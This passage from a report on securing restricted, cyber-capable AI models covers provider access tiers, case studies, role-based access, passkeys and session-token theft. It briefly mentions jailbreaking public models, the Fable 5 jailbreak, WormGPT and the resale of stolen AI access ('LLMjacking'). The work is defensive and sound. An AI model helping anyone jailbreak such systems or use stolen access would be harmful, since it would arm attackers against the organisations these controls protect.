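The ratings came from expert workshops about outside evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. For someone who can only send requests, the full matrix rates jailbreaking as a high risk and harmful use as a medium one. But for users of restricted models, harmful use probably deserves a high rating too, because someone who steals access to such a model has fewer safeguards to get past.

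### How a provider might assess an applicant

An organisation may be satisfied with its own security and still have to convince the provider. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a framework for deciding who should get AI models with strong cybersecurity abilities. It calls the idea *differential access*, because the aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The provider chooses among three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable:

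- Promote access: make the model widely available, possibly by publishing its weights, and help defenders adopt it.
- Manage access: verify users and give the more trusted ones more capabilities.
- Deny by default: admit only a select few, or keep the model in-house and share only its results.

OpenAI's Daybreak, with its two tiers, resembles managed access. Project Glasswing began closer to denial by default.

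Under the framework, an applicant for advanced capabilities should first meet four baseline criteria. It should have moderately mature security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a working process for overseeing the model's use and responding to threats, and a track record of resolving security incidents. The last criterion could be hard for a young company to meet if it has never had a known incident.

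The provider then rates the applicant on two scales. *Maturity* is how good the applicant's security is and how well it can use the tools, and the evidence can include outside audits and security certificates. *Criticality* is how much other people depend on the applicant. Organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, have priority. So do critical organisations with low maturity, such as many energy companies, though they need extra help. Mature but less critical users, such as independent security researchers, come next, and would probably be the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more dangerous.

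An applicant can score itself on these scales before applying. A high criticality score should also affect its choice of security level, because an organisation that millions of people depend on attracts attackers.

### Case 1: the software supplier

The supplier's likely attackers include opportunists who will take any AI login they can find (OC2), ransomware gangs that could use its flaws to attack 900 customers (OC3), and any of its own staff who can read the list. A state agency might also be interested. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations.

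The supplier chooses SL3 measures for the people and systems that handle the model or its outputs, and SL2 for the rest of the company, with a barrier between the two. It cannot afford SL4, so it limits what a state agency would find if it broke in. The three pipelines scan one product at a time, and engineers repair the flaws they find before the next scan. This keeps the list of unrepaired flaws short, but it delays the discovery of flaws in the other products.

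The supplier should check that its engineers can keep up. If the pipelines find 30 flaws a month and the engineers repair 10, the list of unrepaired flaws grows by 240 in a year. This is a realistic danger, since Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. The supplier accepts access on the condition that it will slow the scans whenever the list exceeds 40 flaws. It repairs most of the existing 120 before it resumes scanning.

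### Case 2: a five-person open-source project

Five volunteers maintain a free software library that thousands of products include. They live in different countries and share no employer, office or login system. They score high on criticality and low on maturity, however good they are at programming.

Direct access would give the five volunteers five accounts to protect and a list of flaws in software that they cannot make anyone update. Their attackers may also be patient. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in 2024, a contributor to a small open-source project spent more than two years gaining the maintainers' trust before planting a hidden way into the software. Five volunteers who may never have met could hardly run the kind of insider programme that SL3 calls for.

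The volunteers turn down direct access and ask an approved organisation to scan the library and send them reports of confirmed flaws with tested repairs. They still have to secure the accounts they use to publish code and the private channel they use to receive the reports, but this is much less work than securing direct access, and they should be doing it anyway.

### Case 3: a laboratory with its own weights

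A laboratory with 25 researchers has adapted a biology model and runs it on its own servers. RAND's levels apply most directly to this case because they cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

The laboratory should first ask what its copy adds to the models that anyone can download. RAND points out that there is no value in securing one copy of a model that is already public. If the laboratory started from such a model, it can give the original and the adapted version the same set of hazardous tasks. Ordinary security is enough if they perform equally well, but if only the adapted version gives dangerous help, a theft would do permanent harm. The cost of running the stolen copy would be unlikely to deter anyone, since RAND put it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024.

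In that case SL3 is the minimum, since any researcher who can read the file might copy it. At this level, the laboratory keeps the weights in one controlled place and gives researchers a software interface that lets them use the model but not easily copy it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access to a model's weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, but the interface makes the limit less important.

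If a state agency is likely to want the model, the laboratory needs SL4, which an organisation of 25 people probably cannot achieve. The laboratory should then either move the weights to a host that can protect them to that level or not keep them.

### The objection that small defenders lose out

The second case illustrates the common complaint that strict requirements widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations. Water utilities, schools and small software projects are frequent targets but are the least able to pass a security review, so the best tools go to large companies that already have good defences.

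The usual response is to offer the capability as a managed service, in which the provider, or a security company it trusts, runs the model and gives the small organisation the results. The small organisation has no model credentials to steal and does not need to hire AI specialists.

This works well for the five volunteers, but it has drawbacks. The service company may need deep access to its customers' systems, so an attacker who breaks into it could reach all of them. It may also charge more than a small utility can pay. Daybreak also bans resale and requests from outsiders, so a business that sells scans would need a separate agreement with OpenAI. A company that uses the volunteers' library could probably still scan it as part of its own security work.

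Providers have started to address the problem. Anthropic has released Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs, and plans to give maintainers of critical open-source software priority when it expands Glasswing. It is also discussing with outside organisations how to review and repair open-source flaws on a larger scale. That work may help volunteer maintainers more than access would.

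Many small organisations have more urgent problems than a lack of advanced AI. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. A utility with the same weakness should fix that first, and it does not need a restricted model to do so. Strict requirements for direct access to restricted models therefore seem justified, provided that critical organisations can get the results of using them another way at a price they can afford.

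### The objection that attackers have other models

Guarding a model achieves little if criminals can get an equally good one elsewhere. They do have other sources. The creator of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot launched in 2023, built it on GPT-J 6B, which anyone can download for free. Criminals can also try to jailbreak public models or buy access that someone else has stolen, a trade known as LLMjacking.

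For easy tasks, these substitutes are good enough, as Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 jailbreak suggested. WormGPT shows that criminals will use weak models when they have nothing better, but not that such a model could carry out the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview completed. The resale argument is also partly self-defeating. Stolen access comes from customers who failed to protect theirs, so if every user organisation relied on thieves going elsewhere, thieves would have many organisations to steal from.

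Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, and the length of that lag limits how long any one closed model is worth protecting. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears nine months after a restricted model's release. Someone who steals the restricted model's weights in month two gains a seven-month lead, while someone who steals them in month eight gains one month. The laboratory should therefore repeat its comparison with public models every few months, and can relax its protection once they catch up.

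The supplier cannot relax its protection in the same way, because its accounts may give access to each new model as the provider releases it. A stolen login that gave access to Mythos Preview in April could give access to Mythos 5.2 by November, so each release would renew the thief's advantage.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and said these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had an interest in making its programme seem urgent. A rival can also match Mythos Preview and still restrict access, as OpenAI does with its specialised cyber models. Attackers benefit if a company releases such a model without effective safeguards, or if they steal access to one.

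If that happens on Anthropic's timetable, attackers could find many of the supplier's 120 flaws themselves by the middle of 2027. The supplier would still have reason to guard the list, because it would save attackers the work of searching and checking. But the supplier should aim to repair the most serious flaws, and get the repairs to customers, before then.

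## Deciding who may use the technology and for what

An organisation that accepts a restricted model must next decide which of its people may use it, and for which tasks. It appoints an accountable person, writes down the permitted purposes, approves named users, sets up a separate workspace, assigns roles, and removes users' access when they no longer need it. The last step is the easiest to neglect, because users rarely report unneeded access.

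### One accountable owner

OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to make one person accountable for safety and oversight, and the same arrangement suits any restricted model. An engineer who contributes to AI security standards argues in a TechRadar opinion article that the accountable person should be able to pause or end access without convening a committee. If an API key leaks on a Friday evening, and security, engineering and legal staff must all agree before anyone cancels it, whoever has it may be able to use it until Monday.

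The supplier gives the job to its head of product security and names a deputy to cover holidays. Either of them can stop access, but neither can grant it alone, because a mistaken grant could expose the company's list of unrepaired flaws. Stopping access by mistake would lose only a few hours of scanning.

The accountable owner doesn't need to hold the "Owner" role in the provider's software. That role carries technical powers. In ChatGPT workspaces, for example, only Owners can create custom roles or assign them to people, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. The supplier gives the Owner role to two IT administrators, who carry out the decisions of the head of product security.

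### Permitted purposes

Daybreak customers may use the models only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. An organisation should set narrower limits for its own users by writing down a specific purpose. "Security research" is too broad because it would cover almost any request. With a purpose such as "find and confirm flaws in the billing product, using a copy of its code on the test network", the engineer knows what she may do and whoever reads the logs knows what to expect.

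The TechRadar article distinguishes four levels of permission for a cybersecurity model: observe, analyse, recommend and act. The supplier lets its three pipelines analyse code and recommend repairs. Actions such as running an exploit need separate sign-off and are allowed only on the test network. The article advises enforcing these limits with software outside the model, so that the model never sets its own permissions.

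The document should include rules for awkward cases. If a customer asks one of the supplier's engineers to check the customer's server, the engineer must refuse, because Daybreak doesn't cover work for outsiders. It is less clear whether Daybreak covers an open-source library inside the supplier's product, so the supplier should ask OpenAI before anyone scans one. OpenAI also advises its own customers to name, before they start, the person who will run the first piece of work and the person who will review it.

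### Approving named users

Each request for access should state the task, the product and an end date. At the supplier, the engineer makes the request, the product team lead confirms the need, the accountable owner approves it and an IT administrator applies it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends this separation of duties in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). Contractors use the same form, and the owner checks that any staff vetting is complete.

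Manual approval can fail because of a simple mistake. In *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency (the IRS), reported that someone had logged in to a large IRS data platform with an unapproved *privileged* account, one with powers beyond an ordinary user's. The cause was an administrative error in the approval process. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reports that an audit in the Australian state of New South Wales found four agencies that had granted access without proper approval. The supplier can catch such errors by comparing its list of approved people with the accounts that exist, which takes a few minutes a week for 40 names.

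An organisation that gives 40 named users access to a model should also check whether they all need it. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests logging the purpose of each use to find out who needs lasting access. If 12 of the 40 haven't opened the model after three months, the owner can remove their access and let them reapply, which reduces the number of logins an attacker could steal to 28.

### A separate workspace

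A *workspace* is a separate area of the provider's service with its own members, settings and history. If the restricted model has its own workspace, the membership list shows who has access, and staff who aren't members can't browse conversations that describe unfixed flaws. Approval applies to a particular workspace, so the supplier must agree the arrangement with OpenAI before moving anything.

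API access needs the same separation. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on an organisation's default project, and only an owner of the whole API organisation can turn it on. The supplier should also be careful with organisation-wide roles, because OpenAI explains that they can give access to every project, while a project role applies only within one. An engineer who needs access to the billing scanner's project should have a role in that project alone.

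A separate workspace creates some extra work. A supplier with Daybreak Red must set up single sign-on there too, and may have to remove two memberships when an employee leaves.

### Roles and attributes

*Role-based access control* (RBAC) attaches permissions to jobs. For example, if an administrator gives someone the role of "flaw reviewer", that person gets all of the role's permissions. *Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) grants or denies access based on facts about the person, the data and the circumstances. A rule might let someone open a product's code if the company has assigned them to that product, the assignment has not expired and they are using a company laptop.

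Role-based access control (RBAC) works better where a few stable jobs need different permissions. It is also easier to review, because anyone can read the list of people in a role. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is better when access depends on several facts at once. A supplier with 12 products and three jobs on each would need 36 roles to keep the products apart, but one ABAC rule could replace them all. However, the rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If the staff directory still lists an engineer on the billing team a month after she left it, she can still read the billing code.

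The supplier assigns roles in the model's workspace, where it needs only four, and applies an ABAC rule in its own code store.

| Role | What the person may do | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Use the model on an assigned product | 32 |
| Reviewer | Use the model, and read all reported flaws in one product | 8 |
| Access administrator | Add and remove people, but not use the model | 2 |
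| Auditor | Read access records and logs, but not change them | 1 |

In ChatGPT, a person has access if any one of their roles grants it, and a role left on "Default" grants it when the workspace setting is on. Administrators can use OpenAI's test function to see what a particular person can access and which settings determine this. The supplier should run this test on its named users and on a few people who should not have access.

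### Standing access and access for a few hours

*Standing access* works at any time until someone removes it. The alternative is *just-in-time access*, where a person asks for access when they need it and software removes it after a set number of hours.

Forty accounts with standing access are open for a combined 40 × 24 × 365 = 350,400 hours a year. If each named user instead opens access for two four-hour sessions a week, the total is 16,640 hours, less than 5% as many. A password stolen at a random moment would then usually not open the model. The protection is weaker against malicious software on a user's laptop, which can wait for the next session. It is also weaker if the system grants every request automatically, because a thief can then make a request in the user's name.

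Requiring a colleague to approve each session would prevent that, but it would take considerable time. Forty people with two sessions a week each would make 4,160 requests a year, or about 16 every working day. If each request took ten minutes to approve, engineers would spend almost 700 hours a year waiting.

The supplier therefore gives researchers access for the length of an assignment, such as the engineer's two weeks, with an automatic end date. It reserves hourly access for tasks that are rare and could do serious damage:

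- opening the complete list of unrepaired flaws
- using a model that writes exploits
- creating API keys
- changing who has access

There might be three such requests a week, and a delay of half an hour rarely matters unless criminals are already attacking a flaw in one of the supplier's products. For such emergencies, the owner approves access in advance for whichever engineer is on call, and gets an alert when the engineer uses it.

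Very short grants of access may not work well with a hosted model. OpenAI advises allowing about 10 minutes for changes to workspace access and 15 minutes for changes to an API project. Synchronisation can take longer if access depends on the company's staff directory. The supplier has more precise control over its own systems, such as the flaw list.

### Dual authorisation

Under *dual authorisation*, a system carries out an action only after two authorised people have approved it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for leading AI laboratories, applies the rule especially to operations on model weights and the cryptographic keys that protect them. A user organisation can reserve it for actions that are rare, harmful and hard to undo. The supplier requires it for exporting the full flaw list, making someone an administrator and switching off logs. The laboratory with its own biology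 model would require it for copying the weights. Neither should require it for removing access, because a second approval would only add delay.

Software has to enforce the requirement for two approvals, because a dishonest administrator who can act alone could ignore a written policy. Under OpenAI's instructions, a single workspace Owner can assign a role. The supplier can instead control access through groups in its own directory and require two approvals there for any change to those groups. It must also restrict the workspace Owners, who could otherwise assign a role directly, and raise an alert if they do.

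Two people can still collude. The SL5 standard repeats US government guidance that organisations should consider rotating approval duties, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee to count on a particular partner. If the software picks the second approver at random from five colleagues, one of whom is an accomplice, the accomplice gets the request only one time in five. But the employee could keep withdrawing the request and trying again, so the software should record withdrawn requests and limit them. For operations on weights, the standard also requires at least one of the two people to have passed the highest level of vetting.

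Approving requests out of habit is probably the more common danger in a company like the supplier. An approver who sees 16 requests a day, all of them legitimate, is likely to stop reading them, but could ask what each is for if there were only three a week. The request should give specifics, such as "export 14 billing flaws to the repair team's server", and the approver should know the product well enough to notice if something is wrong. The supplier can check how long approvals take, because if most arrive within five seconds, nobody is reading the requests. It can also send an occasional false request that an attentive approver would refuse.

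An administrator who can reset the second approver's login may be able to approve their own request. Approvers should therefore not be able to take over each other's accounts.

### Single sign-on and automatic removal

Closing someone's account in the supplier's staff directory stops them from signing in through single sign-on, but it does not necessarily delete their account with the provider or end a session that is already open. With *automatic provisioning*, the directory sends each connected service a message when someone joins, changes group or leaves, and the service adds or removes their account. Most services use the SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) standard for these messages.

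The way an organisation provisions accounts affects how it removes them, according to Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning*. Just-in-time (JIT) provisioning creates an account when someone first signs in. If the company later removes that person from the Claude application in its directory, they can't log in again, but they stay on the member list until an administrator removes them. If the administrator removes them only in Claude, their account comes back the next time they sign in. With SCIM, removing someone from the directory application also removes their account.

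This happens quickly but not instantly. Microsoft's Entra directory sends changes to Anthropic every 40 minutes. OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ* says that most directories synchronise every 30 to 40 minutes, though some, such as Okta, do so immediately. The supplier must also make sure that every part of its account is connected. The FAQ describes separate connections for ChatGPT and the API, while a newer OpenAI page describes one that eligible enterprise customers can use for both.

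Several kinds of access can survive the process:

| What can remain | Why | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An account that someone added by hand | OpenAI's automatic removal covers only accounts that the directory manages | Add people only through the directory |
| An account whose owner the company has merely suspended | Some directories keep the person assigned to the application | Remove the assignment or group membership too |
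| Anthropic's Primary Owner | Synchronisation skips this one account | Transfer the role before the person leaves |
| API keys and other tokens | They can work without a new sign-in | Cancel or replace every one the person could read |
| An open session | Removing the right to sign in may not end it | Sign the person out of all devices |

Anyone who relies on automatic account removal should test it. In *Claude AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Feist (2026) reported that the directory successfully created Claude accounts but produced an error when it tried to remove them. The fault may have been specific to that set-up. The supplier can test its own set-up in an hour by creating a test account, signing in, removing the account from the directory and timing how long the account can still send requests.

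Automatic provisioning may also require a more expensive plan. Anthropic doesn't offer SCIM on its Team plan, and OpenAI limits it to certain enterprise, education and API customers. A company with 40 named users can manage without SCIM. Removing ten people a year by hand is little work, though finding out about each departure on the day it happens is harder.

### Joiners, movers and leavers

A new employee should start without access to the restricted model and apply when a task requires it. When someone leaves, the manager enters the date in the personnel system before the last day, which starts the removal of their access. The supplier also collects the person's laptop and security keys, since a laptop may still hold an open session. Equipment can go uncollected when many people leave at once. MeriTalk, a news service covering government technology, reports that the Treasury Inspector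 General for Tax Administration examined more than 32,000 items of IT equipment assigned to about 22,000 employees who left the IRS between April and July 2025. In November 2025, the IRS still listed 1,308 of those items, or 4%, as unreturned.

People who change jobs inside the company are easier to miss than people who leave, because their login should still work. The safest rule is to remove access to the restricted model whenever someone's position changes and make them apply again. Some directories can remove access automatically by tying it to the position.

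Suppose 10 of the supplier's 40 named users leave or change role each year. If the supplier relies on a quarterly review, these changes can fall anywhere between two reviews, so each account stays open for about 45 days on average. That makes 450 account-days of unneeded access a year, so on a typical day at least one person has access they shouldn't have. Removing access within a day would reduce the total to at most 10 account-days.

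The result depends on the daily process covering everyone who leaves or changes role. If six of the ten leave and four change role, and the process covers only leavers, the total is 6 × 1 + 4 × 45 = 186 account-days. Reviews are still necessary when the process covers both groups, because notices can be lost. If one notice in ten is lost, a quarterly review limits the total to about 54 account-days. Without a review, nobody may ever close that account.

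### How often organisations fail to remove access

The best figures on how promptly organisations remove access come from auditors of public bodies. In audits for the year to June 2021, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) checked whether 18 major government entities followed a rule to remove users' access on the day they no longer need it. *Management of ICT System Access* reports that eight didn't apply the rule adequately. In five of those eight, someone used an account after its owner no longer needed it. The main cause was late notice that a person had left or a contract had ended, and confusion between personnel and IT departments made it worse.

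A later audit found that the Australian Defence Department had failed to end 1,451 users' network access on time. Former staff and contractors had logged in and accessed data almost 2,000 times. These figures don't show how many had bad intentions, and many organisations would be unable to tell, since 78% of the entities that the Australian National Audit Office audited in 2022–23 had no controls for detecting such access. Defence has since automated the removal of leavers' access, according to iTnews' *Defence automates IT access removal for ex-employees*.

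In the United States, TIGTA (2025) compared personnel status with access rights across 276 sensitive IRS systems. On 13 July 2023, those systems had 91,661 authorised users, and 279 people whom the IRS had recorded as departed still had access to at least one system. That is about 3 per 1,000 users, but the share of leavers who kept access must have been higher, since most users hadn't left. The IRS had removed all 279 from its network, which gave it a second barrier. An organisation that uses a hosted model may not have this second barrier, because staff can often reach the model from any internet connection.

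TIGTA's 2026 audit of the data platform shows how an automatic process can fail without anyone noticing. The IRS's access system should have notified the platform team when it withdrew a person's rights, but nobody had set up the notices correctly. Some people whose rights had been withdrawn kept access to 38 datasets, including one with records on more than 360 million taxpayers, and some of these people logged in. TIGTA checked the logs and found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records. The platform team found the accounts through its own manual review and removed them.

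There is less evidence on excess permissions. iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* reports weaknesses in controlling privileged accounts at nine of 26 agencies in New South Wales. This figure counts agencies, so it doesn't show how many people had more access than their jobs required. All these organisations are public bodies, and private companies that use restricted models may do better or worse. But the causes, such as late notices and unclear responsibilities, could easily occur at a supplier with 600 staff.

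### Reviews and signs of failure

The Cloud Security Alliance requires an access review at least once a year and suggests a quarterly one. At the supplier, each product lead receives a list showing who has access to that product, what they have used it for and when their assignment ends. Access lapses unless the lead confirms that the person still needs it. At five minutes a person, reviewing all 40 takes a little over three hours a quarter.

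An access review that never leads to anyone's removal may be a formality. If the review is the supplier's only control, it should find two or three out-of-date accounts each quarter, so a year without any would mean that nobody is checking. If daily removal works well, a proper review may find nothing. The supplier can test whether reviews are done properly by comparing the list with personnel records, or by leaving a harmless test account in the name of an invented leaver and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

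Shared accounts are a clearer sign of a problem. Three engineers might share a login to save the cost of two seats. Nobody can then tell from the logs which of them sent a request, and when one leaves, the other two have a reason to keep the account open. Where sharing is unavoidable, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a checkout system that assigns the account to one person for a set time.

Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. iTnews reports that staff at one New South Wales agency created two privileged accounts during a change of IT system and did not document them. The supplier should record a reason, an approver and an end date for every exception, and include all exceptions in the quarterly review. A small organisation may have to let one person both approve access requests and carry them out. It can compensate by having someone outside the team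 compare the changes with the approved requests each month.

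## Verifying users at sign-in

A list of 40 approved people protects the model only if the supplier can verify that people signing in are who they claim to be. A password is weak evidence of identity, because anyone who learns it can use it. A *passkey* replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user never sees or types. Security specialists call this *phishing-resistant authentication*, because a fake website cannot capture the sign-in and reuse it.

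### How a passkey resists phishing

When the engineer sets up a passkey, her device creates a pair of linked keys for that one website. The site receives the public key. The private key stays on her device, which may be a laptop, a phone or a *security key*, a small piece of hardware that plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone. Each sign-in then has five steps:

1. The site sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has not used before.
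2. The browser notes the address of the site that sent it and looks for a passkey registered to that address.
3. The engineer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch.
4. Her device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

If a user follows a link to a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly different address, the browser finds no passkey for that address and has nothing to sign with, even if the user misses the difference. The fake page also cannot trick the user's device into releasing the private key, as Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Adds Smartphone Passkeys and Custom YubiKeys for ChatGPT Account Protection* explains. An attacker who recorded an earlier signature could not reuse it, because the next challenge will be different.

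One-time codes lack this link to the address. If the engineer types her password and a six-digit code into the fake page, the attacker's server can pass both to the real site within seconds and receive a session token. This is an *adversary-in-the-middle* attack. It also works against phone prompts, because she is expecting one and will probably approve it. An attacker can also receive texted codes by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, which Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) calls a very real threat. Microsoft will retire text and voice codes for most users of its Entra directory on 1 February 2027, according to WindowsForum's *Entra SMS Retirement in 2027* (2026), so many companies will soon have to replace them.

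Adding a passkey does little for security if the old sign-in methods still work. According to OpenAI, a user with a passkey on an ordinary ChatGPT account can select "Try another method" and enter a password. An attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and a code. The supplier therefore has to switch off the weaker methods.

### Synced passkeys and hardware keys

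Some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account or a password manager, while others stay on one piece of hardware. Both kinds protect against fake login pages.

| | Synced passkey | Hardware security key |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Someone who takes over the cloud account may get the passkey | The private key cannot leave the hardware |
| Loss | The passkey returns when the user signs in to the cloud account on a new device | The passkey is gone, so the user needs a second registered key |
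| Cost | Usually nothing extra | $68 for two at OpenAI's discounted price, plus delivery and replacements |
| Recovery | Only as safe as the cloud account's own recovery process | The spare key, or the employer's recovery process if both are lost |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts synced passkeys, with conditions, at the second of its three levels of sign-in assurance. It excludes them from the third because a key must be exportable to be synced. Yubico's *New NIST guidance on passkeys* adds that a business using synced passkeys needs several compensating controls, many of which it would not need with hardware keys. Yubico makes security keys, but the point is sound. For example, an engineer could sync her work passkey to a family tablet, and the supplier would have to prevent that or accept the risk.

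Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* argues against hardware passkeys because someone has to send them out and replace lost ones, people with limited dexterity or vision may find them hard to use, and they may be unavailable in some countries. Forrester suggests that software passkeys, with secure synchronisation and continuous checks on the user's behaviour and circumstances, could be more convenient.

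That argument is reasonable for 600 employees, but the extra cost is small for the few who use a restricted model. The supplier would need 43 pairs of keys, for its 40 named users, two access administrators and one auditor. At $68 a pair, they would cost about $2,900. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* puts that price at less than half of retail. Even at the retail price, the total of over $5,800 would be less than the cost of a few weeks of one engineer's time. The supplier gives hardware keys to these 43 people and lets everyone else use synced passkeys.

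### How account recovery can undo the protection

An attacker can call the supplier's help desk, pretend to be the billing engineer, and say that she has lost both her security keys and has an urgent deadline. If the help desk registers a new key over the phone, the attacker can sign in. The passkey's cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the attacker now has a genuine passkey for the account. Privacy Guides describes deceiving support staff as a common way to take over accounts.

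OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts, disables recovery by email and text message. Instead, the user saves a set of recovery keys, each of which works once. After someone enters a key, the account stays locked for 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice. Support staff cannot reset the password or add a new sign-in method, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, so a user who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

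The supplier cannot use this setting because OpenAI does not offer it for enterprise-managed accounts. It must write its own recovery procedure, which can be less strict because the supplier knows its staff. An employee who has lost both keys comes to the office, where a manager who knows her confirms her identity. If she works far away, the help desk calls her back on the number in her personnel file, and her manager joins by video. Two IT administrators then approve the new key, cancel the old ones and end all her open sessions.

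A face or voice on a call is weaker evidence of identity than a person in the room, so after a remote recovery the user waits 48 hours before using the restricted model again. She can do other work in the meantime. If four people a year need remote recovery, the supplier loses up to eight working days of model use. Registering two keys for each person, and keeping one of them away from the laptop bag, should make remote recovery rare.

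### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI announced the setting on 30 April 2026 in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* and made it compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the most capable and permissive cyber models. At that stage, members could enrol with passkeys held in software. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication.

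OpenAI then tightened the rule for individuals by requiring a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, but extended the deadline to 1 October for existing users. The September requirement applies only to those who join the programme as individuals, although Yubico (2026) described it as covering all members.

When an individual member registers a key, OpenAI uses signed information from the key about its model to confirm that the private key cannot be exported. Passkeys on phones or in password managers fail this check, as do two models of TrustKey security key. OpenAI can withdraw Daybreak access if the member later turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key. To regain access, the member must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply.

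Organisations get much less scrutiny under the April alternative:

| | Individual member | Organisation that attests |
|---|---|---|
| Type of passkey | OpenAI checks the hardware | The organisation chooses, and synced passkeys may qualify |
| Passwords and texted codes | OpenAI disables them | The organisation may leave them on as a fallback |
| Recovery | Recovery keys and a 48-hour wait | Whatever the organisation's help desk does |
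| Length of sessions | OpenAI shortens them | The organisation's and provider's ordinary settings |
| A later lapse | Access can end | OpenAI may not find out |

The difference arises because, with single sign-on, the organisation's own login system checks the user and sends OpenAI the result. That system can also report which sign-in method the person used, but OpenAI would still have to trust the report. OpenAI now refers organisations to a separate set of onboarding requirements, which may go further than the April attestation. The published condition for Daybreak Red, enforced single sign-on, does not show whether they do, because a company can enforce single sign-on with a password and a texted code.

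Oddly, a freelance researcher with Daybreak Blue must prove that they have a hardware key, while an employee whose company has Daybreak Red can use more permissive models on the basis of the company's attestation alone. OpenAI said in April that it expected to extend this work to enterprise accounts. Until it does, the supplier can follow the rules for individuals. It can also test its attestation in a few minutes by trying to sign in to a named user's account with a password, a code and a phone prompt in turn, and checking that each attempt fails.

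### What a passkey does not stop

A passkey protects only the sign-in itself. Afterwards, the browser sends a session token with every request, and the site does not ask for the passkey again until the session ends. Malicious software on the laptop can copy this token. An attacker who loads it into another browser is then signed in without seeing a login page or being asked for the passkey.

Programs called *infostealers* copy passwords, tokens and API keys from infected computers on a large scale, and their operators sell the stolen data in bundles called *logs*. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who advertise stolen AI session tokens along with software that checks whether the tokens still work.

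#### Okta's count of stolen tokens

Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, analysed a set of logs that criminals released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away such samples to attract paying subscribers. The set held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a doctored copy of the computer game *Hearts of Iron IV* that contained an infostealer.

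Okta's researchers searched the files for patterns that match known kinds of token. They found 561 ordinary session cookies from Anthropic on 404 machines, and 164 of the cookies had not expired when the data was released. They separately counted JSON Web Tokens, which contain information about the user's permissions, sometimes in encrypted form. They found 555 unencrypted ones that probably gave access to AI services, and 2,937 encrypted ones, most of them issued by OpenAI. Across both forms, 1,843 had not expired on the release date, which is slightly more than half if they all come from those 3,492 tokens.

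That figure counts tokens, and one person can have several. Okta does not report signing in with any of them, and some may have stopped working because the user signed out or the provider cancelled them. The study does not show how many belonged to businesses, or whether any gave access to a restricted model. Because every machine in the sample was infected, the study also gives no estimate of how common infection is.

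Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting Google tokens as AI-related. Google tokens were on 4,144 machines, or 71%, but the same token opens Gmail and Google's other services, and many of those users may never have used its AI. Anthropic's cookies were on 7%. Okta also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a product that detects stolen sessions. The study still shows that anyone with access to Telegram can get AI tokens that appear usable, and that a hardware key would not have kept those tokens out of the logs.

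### Protecting the session after sign-in

*Managed devices* reduce the chance of infection. The supplier configures and monitors these laptops and allows only approved programs to run, so a doctored game would not start. This is a serious inconvenience for security engineers, who often need unusual tools and would have to wait for approval. The supplier can buy some of them a second computer for testing such tools, which they would never use to sign in to the model.

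Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works. If a token is stolen at a random point in a 30-day session, the thief has 15 days left on average. In a 12-hour session, the average is six hours, and the token will probably expire before anyone buys it. One extra 15-second sign-in each working day would take the 40 users about 37 hours a year in total. However, an infostealer that stays on the laptop can copy each new token. The supplier must also check which session it is shortening, because single sign-on may create one session with the supplier's login system and another with the provider. A stolen provider token works until the provider's session ends, even if the supplier's session has already expired.

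A token tied to one device is useless on another. With Device-Bound Session Credentials, which Chrome 145 for Windows supports, the laptop holds a private key that the browser needs to keep the session going. Okta says the technique is in its early days because each website must also add support, so the supplier cannot adopt it alone. Engineers who prefer an unsupported browser may also have to switch. An earlier defence encrypted the sensitive data that Chrome stores, but infostealer developers found ways round it.

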